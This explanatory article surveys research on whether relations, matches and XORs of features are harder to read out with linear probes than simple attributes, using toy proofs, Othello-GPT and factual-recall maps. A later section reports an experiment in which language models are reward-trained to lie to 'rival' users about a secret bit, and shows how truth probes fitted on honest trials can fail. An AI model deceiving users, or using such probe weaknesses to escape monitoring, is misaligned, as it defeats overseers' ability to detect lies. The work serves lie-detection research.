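# Are relational concepts harder to read out linearly than entity attributes?

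## Attributes, relations and linear readout

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. One of its most common tools for language models is the linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model at some point in a text to predict whether a given concept is present. Probes work well for many simple properties, such as whether a film review is positive. Safety researchers would like to use them to detect harder concepts, such as whether a model is asserting something it represents as false or acting against its assigned goal. These concepts are relations because each depends on two things at once. It is unsettled whether networks encode relations in as readable a form as simple properties, partly because people define "relation" and "readable" differently.

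### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer at a time. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms each token's vector by itself. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

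h(this layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + MLP output

The vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. An *activation* is this vector at one layer and one token. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 activations for a text of 100 tokens, so the claim that "the model represents X" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the token.

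The choice of token matters a lot when probing for relations. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in "Alice lives in Paris" the activations at "Alice" cannot contain the city. A probe placed there would fail whether or not the model represents the relation linearly.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

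where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it. To find w and b, a researcher records activations on labelled texts and fits the weights to the labels. If the probe then works on texts that played no part in the fitting, the property is *linearly decodable* at that layer and token.

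Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probing for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. Their paper shows a photograph of a lion next to a page of raw data. The data hold more information, but a person can recognize the danger quickly only from the photograph. Similarly, later layers of a network cannot add information about the input, but they can put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A linear probe measures how far they have done so.

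Studies often score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which compares ways to merge token activations into one vector, defines AUROC as the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC needs no threshold, so it is useful before anyone has decided how many false alarms a monitor may raise.

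A *nonlinear probe* can compute more than a weighted sum of the entries of h. It may be a small neural network or a *quadratic probe*, whose score also includes products of pairs of entries of h. If the two entries in each product come from different vectors, such as the activations at two words, the probe is *bilinear*.

### Why a weighted sum should work at all

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores a concept as a direction in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum

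h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α states how strongly that concept is present. Gender is the textbook attribute. In early word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one direction served for both pairs. If such a direction exists, a probe whose w points along it will recover the attribute. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, start from the same assumption.

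The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are represented linearly, is false as stated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is that some concepts are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute this, since any concept that fails the test can be excluded from the "some". They propose that every claim specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The claim "relations are nonlinear" specifies none of these.

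There is still a reason to suspect that relations differ. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a scene with a duck and a capybara. Adding the duck vector to the capybara vector gives the same total whichever animal sits on the other, so a plain sum loses the relation. But they also describe an easy repair. Let x be the animal on top and y the animal below, and store

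r = Ax + By

with two different matrices A and B. Swapping the animals now changes r, and a linear probe pointing along A·(duck) can read "duck on top". Order and role are therefore no obstacle to linear readout in principle. A match between the two role-holders is a worse problem, because, as with exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two features is true), neither of them alone predicts the answer.

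### Three things called relational

An *attribute* is a property of a single thing, such as the language of a word, while a *relation* depends on two or more things together. Researchers use "relation" for at least three situations, and a probe has to do something quite different in each.

One kind of relation is a stored fact, such as the link from France to Paris. Training leaves this link in the model's weights, and a prompt about France's capital retrieves it. Once the researcher fixes the relation to "capital of", however, the answer depends only on the subject, so for a probe reading the activation at "France", "has Paris as its capital" is in effect an attribute of France. As this would suggest, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that answers could be linearly decoded from subject activations in five language models. Even among stored facts, though, Lee and colleagues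 report that a linear map captures the step from country to capital but not the one from company to chief executive.

A *binding* is a pairing that exists only in the current text, such as Alice living in Paris and Bob living in London. The model cannot get these pairs from its weights. It also cannot get them from the list of words alone, because swapping the cities leaves that list unchanged. It has to move information between tokens to track who lives where. A probe for stored facts can succeed by recognising the subject, but for bindings that strategy scores at chance if Alice lives in each city equally often across the texts.

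A match or *mismatch* depends on two states. Suppose a model asserts that a bridge is safe. The assertion is a lie only if the model believes the bridge is unsafe, and changing either the belief or the assertion would make the statement honest. A network could represent both states in perfectly readable form without ever comparing them. It could also compare them and write the result along a dedicated direction, where a linear probe would easily find it.

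A relation can be easier to read out linearly than an attribute. Researchers trained a small transformer on move records of the board game Othello and probed it for the state of the board. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues take this as a lesson about choosing the right feature, but it also bears on relations, because "my stone" means that the stone's colour matches that of the player whose turn it is. How easily a variable can be read out seems to depend on whether computing it helps the network with its task.

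So a successful linear readout for France and Paris is no evidence about Alice and Bob. A model that tracks where each person lives may never compute whether two people live in the same place. A study's title is a poor guide to which case it covers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) tests the language, tense and truth of an input, among other things, and the first two are attributes by the definition above.

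### Four questions inside the title question

"Harder to read out linearly" bundles together four questions, and studies regularly answer one of them and get cited for another.

A failed probe does not show that a relation is absent. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude "not encoded" from low probe accuracy, since the probe may be too weak. The probe may also have been applied to the wrong token. The best available evidence for absence is that several kinds of probe all fail at the places where later computation would need the information.

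In the narrow sense, the question is whether a linear probe can read a concept from one activation. Even a successful probe calls for some caution, because a rich enough mixture of the input makes nearly anything linearly readable, whether or not training contributed. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables into a simulated network with random, untrained weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly.

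How well a probe works on new kinds of data varies a lot by concept. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for an attribute of sentences transferred to grammatical phenomena they had not been fitted on, though they did better on their own phenomenon, by 6.6% to 14% on average depending on where in the sentence they read. Truth probes have transferred less reliably. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how early ones failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had picked up something that only correlated with truth in their training data. A change in formatting alone can also lower a probe's score. In tests on random networks in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes scored 20.6–28.9% on fresh numbered text and 11.1–12.2% on the same text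 without the numbers. The paper cautions that a failed transfer does not show that the information is gone.

*Does the model use the direction?* Decodable information may be left over from an earlier step. One test erases the direction from the activation,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Another, activation patching, copies the component along w from a run on one text into a run on another and looks for a matching change in the output. Erasure is easier to interpret when behaviour does change. If nothing happens, Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

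*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) illustrates the difference between information that a probe can read and information that the model is using. The experiment had models evaluate nested true/false expressions step by step, and measured how cleanly the "true" and "false" cases of each intermediate answer separated. Separation peaked just before the model wrote that answer, fell, and rose again when a later step needed it, but linear probes stayed accurate long after the first peak. This may not matter for a monitor, which only needs a signal that correlates reliably with the danger, but it matters for anyone who wants to change behaviour by pushing along w. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it.

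### A fair test

Most comparisons of attributes with relations take an attribute result from one study and a relation result from another, with different models, texts and probes. A fair test would hold all of these fixed. It could use many short texts of the form "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London". The attribute is whether Bob's city is London, and the relation is whether the two people share a city. Both probes use the same number of examples and the same activations, taken at the end of the text. Each label is "yes" half the time, and every city appears equally often in matching and non-matching texts, so that no single word predicts the relation.

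The test then fits a linear and a nonlinear probe to each label and compares the performance gaps between the two probes. If the nonlinear probe outperforms the linear one by much more on the relation than on the attribute, the relation is encoded less linearly. If both probes fail on the relation, the information is probably missing from that vector, and the result is not evidence about linearity.

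The gap needs a check of its own, because a flexible probe can learn a task that the activations do not really encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed the standard one. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested an attribute of words (part of speech) and a relation between words (which other word each one depends on grammatically) in ELMo, a language model from 2018:

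| Target | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

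MLP probes improved accuracy by 0.1 points for the attribute and by up to 4.9 for the relation, which on its own suggests that the relation is harder to read out linearly. But the MLPs were also about ten points better than the bilinear probe at learning random labels, so their extra accuracy may come from the probe rather than the representation. The relation was also never tested with a linear probe on one vector, since even the simplest probe for it multiplied two activations together.

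Probe accuracy can be badly misleading without a control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe placed the correct object colour in its top ten 82–88% of the time in all six models. The same probe scored 88–99% with shuffled labels, so its high accuracy is not evidence that it recovered colour.

The control also has to match the shortcut that the probe might use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised the original design because it gives a word like "love" one fixed label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could have scored well just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so one control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. For the two-city texts, the equivalent would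 be to shuffle the "same city" labels among texts that share Bob's city.

A small gap between linear and nonlinear probes can also mislead, because nonlinear probes have more to fit and need more data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found across 72 settings that, with 300 examples, a kernel classifier typically scored 0.068 AUROC below the linear probe and an MLP 0.015 below. A study of that size could miss nonlinear structure.

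Garg and Shani (2026) ran the closest recent equivalent of this test in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They changed either a colour or a spatial relation ("on" to "beneath") in image captions and tested whether a linear probe fitted on the original captions would predict the new label. The classes were balanced, and the score was accuracy minus chance. In the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images, a probe on the vector summarising the whole caption scored 0.312 for colour and 0.070 for the spatial relation. A probe on word counts alone scored 0.332 and 0.372, so the relation was no harder than the colour to predict from the words themselves.

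A linear probe reads attributes from CLIP's summary vector much better than relations, but nonlinear encoding of the relation explains little of the gap. On the one data split where Garg and Shani tried an MLP, the spatial score rose only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe at the token of the relation word itself scored 0.930, close to the maximum, so CLIP encodes the word there but mostly loses it when compressing the caption into the summary vector. Reading the word "on" at its own position also doesn't show that a probe could read which object is on which.

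## Why a match between two features can escape a linear probe

The bridge example reduces to two yes/no features. Let s stand for the model's belief, with +1 for "safe" and −1 for "unsafe", and let a stand for its assertion in the same code. Suppose the model stores each feature along a direction of its own, so that

h = s·u + a·v

where u and v are vectors pointing along different lines. One linear probe can read the belief from h without error, and another can read the assertion. No linear probe can read whether the two match, because a match depends on the pair and the probe only adds up separate contributions.

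### Four cases and one line

Take any weights w and any constant b. The score w·h + b works out to ps + qa + b, where p = w·u and q = w·v. A mismatch detector needs a positive score for both kinds of mismatch and a negative score for both kinds of match:

- believes unsafe, asserts safe: −p + q + b > 0
- believes safe, asserts unsafe: p − q + b > 0
- believes safe, asserts safe: p + q + b < 0
- believes unsafe, asserts unsafe: −p − q + b < 0

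Reversing the signs in the last two lines makes them end in "> 0" too. Adding all four lines then cancels every p, q and b and leaves 0 > 0, so no weights can meet all four conditions. The lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* use essentially the same proof, with features coded as 0 and 1, to show the classic limitation of the perceptron, an early single-layer neural network.

A linear probe can still get three of the four cases right. The score a − s − 1 is positive only for the dangerous lie, when the model believes the bridge is unsafe and asserts that it is safe. A probe using this score misses the opposite lie, when the model believes the bridge is safe and asserts that it is unsafe. If the four cases are equally common, the probe's accuracy is 75%, and a reader could easily mistake it for a weak but general lie detector.

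AUROC is less misleading here, because when the cases are equally common, every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever its weights. The two mismatches score b + (q − p) and b − (q − p), which are equally far above and below b, and the scores of the two matches are also equally far above and below b. A random mismatch therefore outscores a random match half the time, counting a tie as half.

Standard fitting methods do not even find the 75% line. A least-squares fit to XOR sets both weights to zero and outputs ½ for every input, as shown in the notes *Deep Feedforward Networks*. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested whether probes could detect that two ±1 features, placed at random in a 64-dimensional space, were equal. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on matches and on mismatches) of 0.501, and a quadratic probe reached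 1.000.

The proof assumes that h depends on the pair only through s·u + a·v. A match becomes readable if the probe can multiply or the model adds a third term to h.

### A product in the probe

A quadratic probe computes

score = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ + w·h + b

where the sum runs over pairs of entries of h, and Q holds one weight per pair. Since u and v point along different lines, some vector c reads only the belief (c·h = s) and some vector d reads only the assertion (d·h = a). The probe

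score = −(c·h)(d·h) = −s·a

then gives +1 for every mismatch and −1 for every match. The bilinear version suits comparisons between two places, such as two words or two image patches.

Lee and Kondor give a reason for trying products before other nonlinear functions. Two networks with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by a change of coordinates. Ideally, a probe family would work equally well in either set of coordinates. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families built from weighted sums of a finite set of functions, only polynomials up to a fixed degree do so for every such change. Linear probes are polynomials of degree one, and quadratic probes, which add products of activations, are polynomials of degree two.

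A full quadratic probe is hard to fit in practice because it has so many weights. For an activation with 4,096 entries, it has about 8.4 million, while a probe with a single product, like the one above, has about 8,000. Lee and Kondor compared the two on subject–verb agreement in English, a match between the grammatical number of two words. They fitted 30 linear probes at each word, then combined the 60 resulting scores in different ways. In three small models from the open Pythia family, a linear combination reached AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.755, the full quadratic reached 0.819 to 0.872, and the single product reached 0.901 to 0.955. The full quadratic scored at least 0.995 on its training data, so it had overfitted. A bilinear probe fitted directly to the raw activations did worse still, with an AUROC at least 0.20 below that of the single product.

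The linear combination scored well above 0.5, which the proof seems to rule out, most likely because the four combinations of singular and plural were not equally common. The same thing may have happened, more strongly, with what Lee and Kondor call policy mismatch, where a model either complies with a risky prompt or refuses a harmless one. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score reached a respectable AUROC of 0.906, against 0.976 for the single product, but most of that 0.906 may come from whichever kind of mismatch is more common in the test set.

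A quadratic probe makes the comparison itself, so its success does not show that the model ever put the belief and the assertion together.

### A third direction in the model

A transformer's MLP layers can do the comparison instead. In many networks each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation and applies a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons are enough:

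ReLU(s − a) + ReLU(a − s) = |s − a|

The first neuron reads h along c − d and the second along d − c. For any combination of belief and assertion at most one of them is active. If both write their output along a third direction t, the activation becomes

h′ = s·u + a·v + |s − a|·t

A linear probe that reads only t now gets 0 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. The four cases used to sit at the corners of a flat parallelogram, with the matches at opposite corners. The neurons move the two mismatches out of that plane, so another plane can now separate them from the matches.

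| Belief s | Assertion a | Relation | Best linear score, a − s − 1 | Product s·a | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | match | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | match | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | mismatch | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | mismatch | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The third term does not have to be the mismatch. If s and a take the values 0 and 1,

XOR = s + a − 2·(s AND a)

so a model that stores "both are true" along a separate direction has also made the XOR linearly readable. The probe supplies the subtraction. Nearly any third quantity will do, provided that it depends on the pair in a way that separate contributions from s and a cannot reproduce. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a match that the model has no use for and never computed as such.

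### How a dataset turns a relation into an attribute

A linear probe can also appear to detect mismatches when h has no third term. Suppose every text in a dataset concerns a bridge that the model believes is unsafe, so that s = −1. A mismatch then occurs exactly when a = +1. The labels "lie" and "asserts that the bridge is safe" agree on every example, so a probe that reads the direction v scores perfectly. Testing on held-out texts from the same dataset will not reveal the problem, because the model's belief is fixed in them too.

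This probe is wrong every time on bridges that the model believes are safe. It flags each honest "safe" as a mismatch and misses each false "unsafe". The collapse can also be partial. If the model believes 90% of the bridges are unsafe, the assertion alone predicts mismatch with 90% accuracy. A lie-detection study could report that accuracy even if its probe detected no relation between belief and assertion.

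The remedy is to include all four combinations of belief and assertion in equal numbers. Belief and assertion, read separately, then give an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in the idealised model, so a linear probe that clearly beats 0.5 on new texts has found a third term besides those two. Balancing on features nobody thought to label is much harder. The same problem also affects probes for attributes. If some second feature never varies in the training data, a probe fitted for an attribute may have partly learned the XOR of the two.

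### XORs that no task calls for

That last worry matters because language models seem to linearly encode XORs even of features with no obvious reason to be compared. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks set out to refute this claim, but the experiments supported it.

Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave three features: whether Alice is the speaker, whether the statement contains a "not", and whether it is true. Marks then fitted linear probes to LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Probes for the XORs of these features were perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried, including "Alice is the speaker XOR the statement has a 'not'", which has no obvious use. In one control, Marks subtracted the average activation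 of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation. A linear probe could then no longer detect negation, but it could still read the XOR of negation and speaker.

If this held for all features, linear probes should almost never transfer between datasets, because any two datasets differ in some feature. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for feature A on data where feature B is always false. A and "A XOR B" agree on every example, so if the model encodes both equally strongly, the fitted weights point halfway between the two directions. When B becomes true, the two directions give opposite predictions and cancel, and the probe drops to chance. There would also be about 2ᴺ features for every N, counting XORs of XORs. But probes often transfer. In Marks's data, a truth probe fitted on Alice's statements worked on Bob's,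 although transfer from plain to negated statements was weaker.

Marks and other researchers proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right:

- *Chance mixing.* A wide network applies so many nonlinear functions to its features that some direction ends up tracking the XOR. Marks repeated the probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and judged this explanation to be wrong.
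- *By-products of useful features.* A model that recognises Michael Jordan needs "first name Michael AND last name Jordan", and an AND makes the XOR readable. Many features that correlate slightly with an AND could do the same in aggregate. Marks put the most weight on this account, while finding it odd that the probes came out so accurate.
- *Interference.* Attention heads that carry A may behave slightly differently when B is present. The vector for A then shifts systematically with B, which is all that a probe needs.
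- *Usefulness.* XOR with "not" is just what a model needs to work out whether a negated statement is true. It may compute such combinations routinely, before later layers determine which ones matter.

These accounts differ on how often a linear probe should be able to read out an XOR, and the evidence is mixed. Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model, with speaker and review sentiment as the features. Probes for each feature scored above 90%, but probes for their XOR reached 75% at best.

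Marks also noticed that the XORs were weakly represented. The negation feature lay along the direction of greatest variation in the activations and the speaker along the third greatest, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. Such a weak signal would do little harm to a probe for A, because fitting would favour the stronger one.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, later showed how this could come about. Newgas trained a small network with 100 yes/no inputs, three of them on at a time, to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs and the network had 1,000 neurons, too few to give each pair its own. Training did not divide the neurons among the pairs. Every neuron read every input, with a weight that was either slightly positive (about 0.1) or more strongly negative (about −0.25), in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂ the neurons fall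 into four classes: A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 on v₁ only, B2 on v₂ only, and C on neither. With a constant of 0.05 added, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, their outputs after the ReLU are:

| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any function of the two inputs. The AND that the network trained for is 4(A + C − B1 − B2). The XOR, which it did not train for, is

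XOR = (20/3)·B1 + (20/3)·B2 − (40/3)·C

as the table confirms row by row. Reading a single input takes weights of at most 4, whereas the XOR needs one above 13. Probe fitting usually penalises large weights. When A and "A XOR B" explain the data equally well, the penalty therefore pushes the probe towards A, which would explain why XORs are readable everywhere and probes still transfer.

The argument depends on the type of penalty. Newgas notes that the preference can flip for some settings of a common penalty that adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. The network is also a toy with a single hidden layer and clean, separate inputs. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values, much the same readout still emerged, which favours chance mixing and seems to conflict with the result from Marks's shuffled model. The results may differ because shuffling a full language model also destroys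 the features that the XOR would combine, while the toy network received its features as inputs.

### Othello, or which variable is basic

So far, s and a have been the attributes, and the match has been derived from them. The researcher chose that division, and a network can learn a different one. The Othello network mentioned earlier is the best-known example.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained that network, an eight-layer model called Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. It received no board or rules, yet learned to make legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. They then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below 20% error, little better than the 27–29% on an untrained network. An MLP probe got down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. The natural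 conclusion was that the model represented the board, but nonlinearly.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reached a different conclusion after noticing neurons that fired on alternate moves. On odd-numbered moves, one of them responded to a white disc on D1 with a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves it responded to the reverse colours. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so the neuron was always responding to an opponent's disc on D1 with the mover's own disc on E2. The network had to predict moves for both sides, and the same rules apply to both when discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

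Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared linear probes for the two descriptions on the same network. The probes reached 75% for black and white and more than 99% for mine and yours, slightly above the 98.7% that an MLP probe reached for black and white. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and found almost the same gap between the linear probes.

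The four-case proof explains the failure, with the roles of attribute and relation exchanged. For an occupied square, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let k be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

colour = m·k

If the network stores m along one direction and k along another, colour is their XOR, and a linear probe cannot read it. Each of the three quantities is the product of the other two, so which of them count as basic depends on which ones the network stores. This can differ from how a person sees them, with colour as the plain attribute and "mine" as a relation between a disc and a player.

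Nanda suspected that the successful MLP probe had extracted m and k and computed their XOR itself. Lee and colleagues distinguish the presence of information from the complexity of the decoder needed to extract it. In those terms, information about the board was present, and extracting it took a complex decoder only because of how the researchers labelled the squares. A gap between linear and nonlinear probes is therefore evidence about a particular label. Before calling a representation nonlinear, a researcher should try relabelling the target relative to other variables the model might track.

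The Othello network also gives an example of the dataset collapse. Nanda fitted a linear probe for colour on odd moves only, and it was nearly perfect. Black is always to move on those moves, so k is constant and colour equals m. The same probe worked reasonably well on even moves once Nanda flipped its output.

The linear probe's 75% accuracy for black and white is probably not even a partial success. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fitted predictors to simple summaries of the moves, which record which player placed each disc but omit all later flips. These predictors reached 80% accuracy on the black/white board, while the linear probe reached 74% in Garg's reanalysis, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead, the equivalent baseline reached 81% and the linear probe reached 99%.

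Othello-GPT also uses the player-relative direction to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along it to turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network seems to have no second linear copy of the board. After the researchers erased the probe directions, a newly fitted probe reached only 33% accuracy, down from 99.4% and no better than guessing among three options. However, Hazineh and colleagues found a linearly readable board even in a one-layer network, where altering it had no comparable effect on the moves.

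### Perfect aliasing

The Othello probes failed visibly, but a probe fitted on collapsed data passes its validation test and starts to fail only when applied to new situations. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) designed an experiment to study this problem in probes meant to read the truth from a model that lies.

In the experiment, a system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. In the main version the prompt also assigns a letter to each value, for example L for 0 and K for 1, and redraws the letters on every trial, so that no letter goes with a particular answer. Jayabahu calls the value that the game requires the model to report the prescribed answer. With 0 and 1 recoded as −1 and +1, and with role +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival,

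prescribed answer = truth × role

On ally trials the role is always +1, so the truth and the prescribed answer have the same label. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. A "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on these trials have identical training data and get identical weights, so accuracy on ally trials can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer.

Rival trials can distinguish a probe that reads truth from one that reads the prescribed answer, because the two labels are opposites in those trials. If a probe ranks rival trials by truth with an AUROC of x, it ranks them by prescribed answer with an AUROC of 1 − x. We would therefore expect a truth probe to score far below 0.5 on a lying model if it had been reading the prescribed answer from the start, so a low score does not by itself show that the model has stopped representing the truth or learned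 to hide it.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs, meaning it ranked those trials almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations.

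The XOR proof also applies to truth, which is the XOR of the prescribed answer and the role. If the final layer held only those two, each along its own direction, no linear probe could recover the truth for both allies and rivals. Jayabahu did not keep the accuracy on ally trials, which is needed to show whether one probe worked for both roles. Still, the second number is consistent with a network that holds the true bit along an additional direction. So is the partial alignment between the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of the reward-trained models.

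When two labels are aliased, a probe may follow either one. Two other reward-trained models, from the Llama and Mistral families, gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also varied the system prompt of a single Llama model without changing its weights. For one prompt, a probe fitted on that prompt and a probe carried over from a reference prompt both got every held-out ally trial right, so a researcher with only the ally data would have had no reason to prefer either. On rival trials, the fitted probe scored 0.080 and the carried-over probe scored 0.986.

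The 1.000 should be treated with more caution than the 0.006. The mixed probe was trained on 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them using equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright. A linear probe could read it by layer 4, and the direction at the final layer may carry only a leftover copy of the prompt.

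To address the copying problem, Jayabahu had models infer the bit from a comparison. The prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. The rule is sometimes "fewer" and sometimes "more", so the bit is the XOR of which queue is longer and which rule applies. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The middle layers of this real model seem to compute the XOR the task requires, as in the ReLU construction, after which a linear probe can read it. A probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates also scored 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two.

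However, the models lied less reliably in this version. In a repeat of the Gemma test, the model deceived rivals on about 55% of trials, and three attempts to train the full behaviour by reward failed. The near-zero score of 0.006 therefore comes only from the game with a stated bit and one-letter answers. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers may not have if their model has never been caught lying.

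## Stored facts: from a subject to its object

A model that completes "The capital of France is" has to get from the activation at "France" to the word "Paris". Researchers have asked whether this step is linear, but here the word describes a map rather than a probe. A linear probe turns an activation into one number, while a linear map turns it into another vector:

o ≈ W·s + b

In this formula s is the activation at the subject, o is a vector from which the model can produce the object, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Each relation has its own W and b, which have to work for every subject. (Strictly, a map with a constant term is "affine", but most of the literature says "linear".)

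A linear map is closely related to a linear probe. To choose its next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final activation with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. If p is the output vector for "Paris", then, leaving out a rescaling step, the score for "Paris" is

p·(W·s + b) = (Wᵀp)·s + p·b

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is a linear probe on s, with weights Wᵀp and constant p·b. So one linear map contains a linear probe for every possible answer, even for answers that appear in none of the examples behind the map.

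### Extracting the map from a model

Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed such maps in 2001 as a way for networks to learn facts, calling them *linear relational embeddings*. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether ordinary language models learn these maps without being designed to. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and derived W from the model's computation instead of fitting it to labelled answers.

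Take the relation "plays the instrument". A prompt lists seven musicians with their instruments and ends with an eighth: "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final-layer activation from which the model produces "trumpet". Everything the model does between the two is some complicated function F, so o = F(s). Close to a known point s₀, any smooth function is almost linear:

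F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. This approximation is bound to work when s is very close to the vector for Miles Davis. The hypothesis is that it also works when s is as far away as the vector for Cat Stevens.

Hernandez and colleagues computed J for eight subjects per relation, each time with the other seven as examples in the prompt, and averaged the results to get W. The average of F(s) − J·s gave them b. The resulting map changed too little from one subject to the next. For four relations that they checked, the true change was about 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the predicted one. They attributed this to layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the model, and corrected for it with a factor β:

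o ≈ β·W·s + b

β was the same for all relations in a model. For GPT-J, setting it to 2.25 raised the average score on the main test from 43% to 59%.

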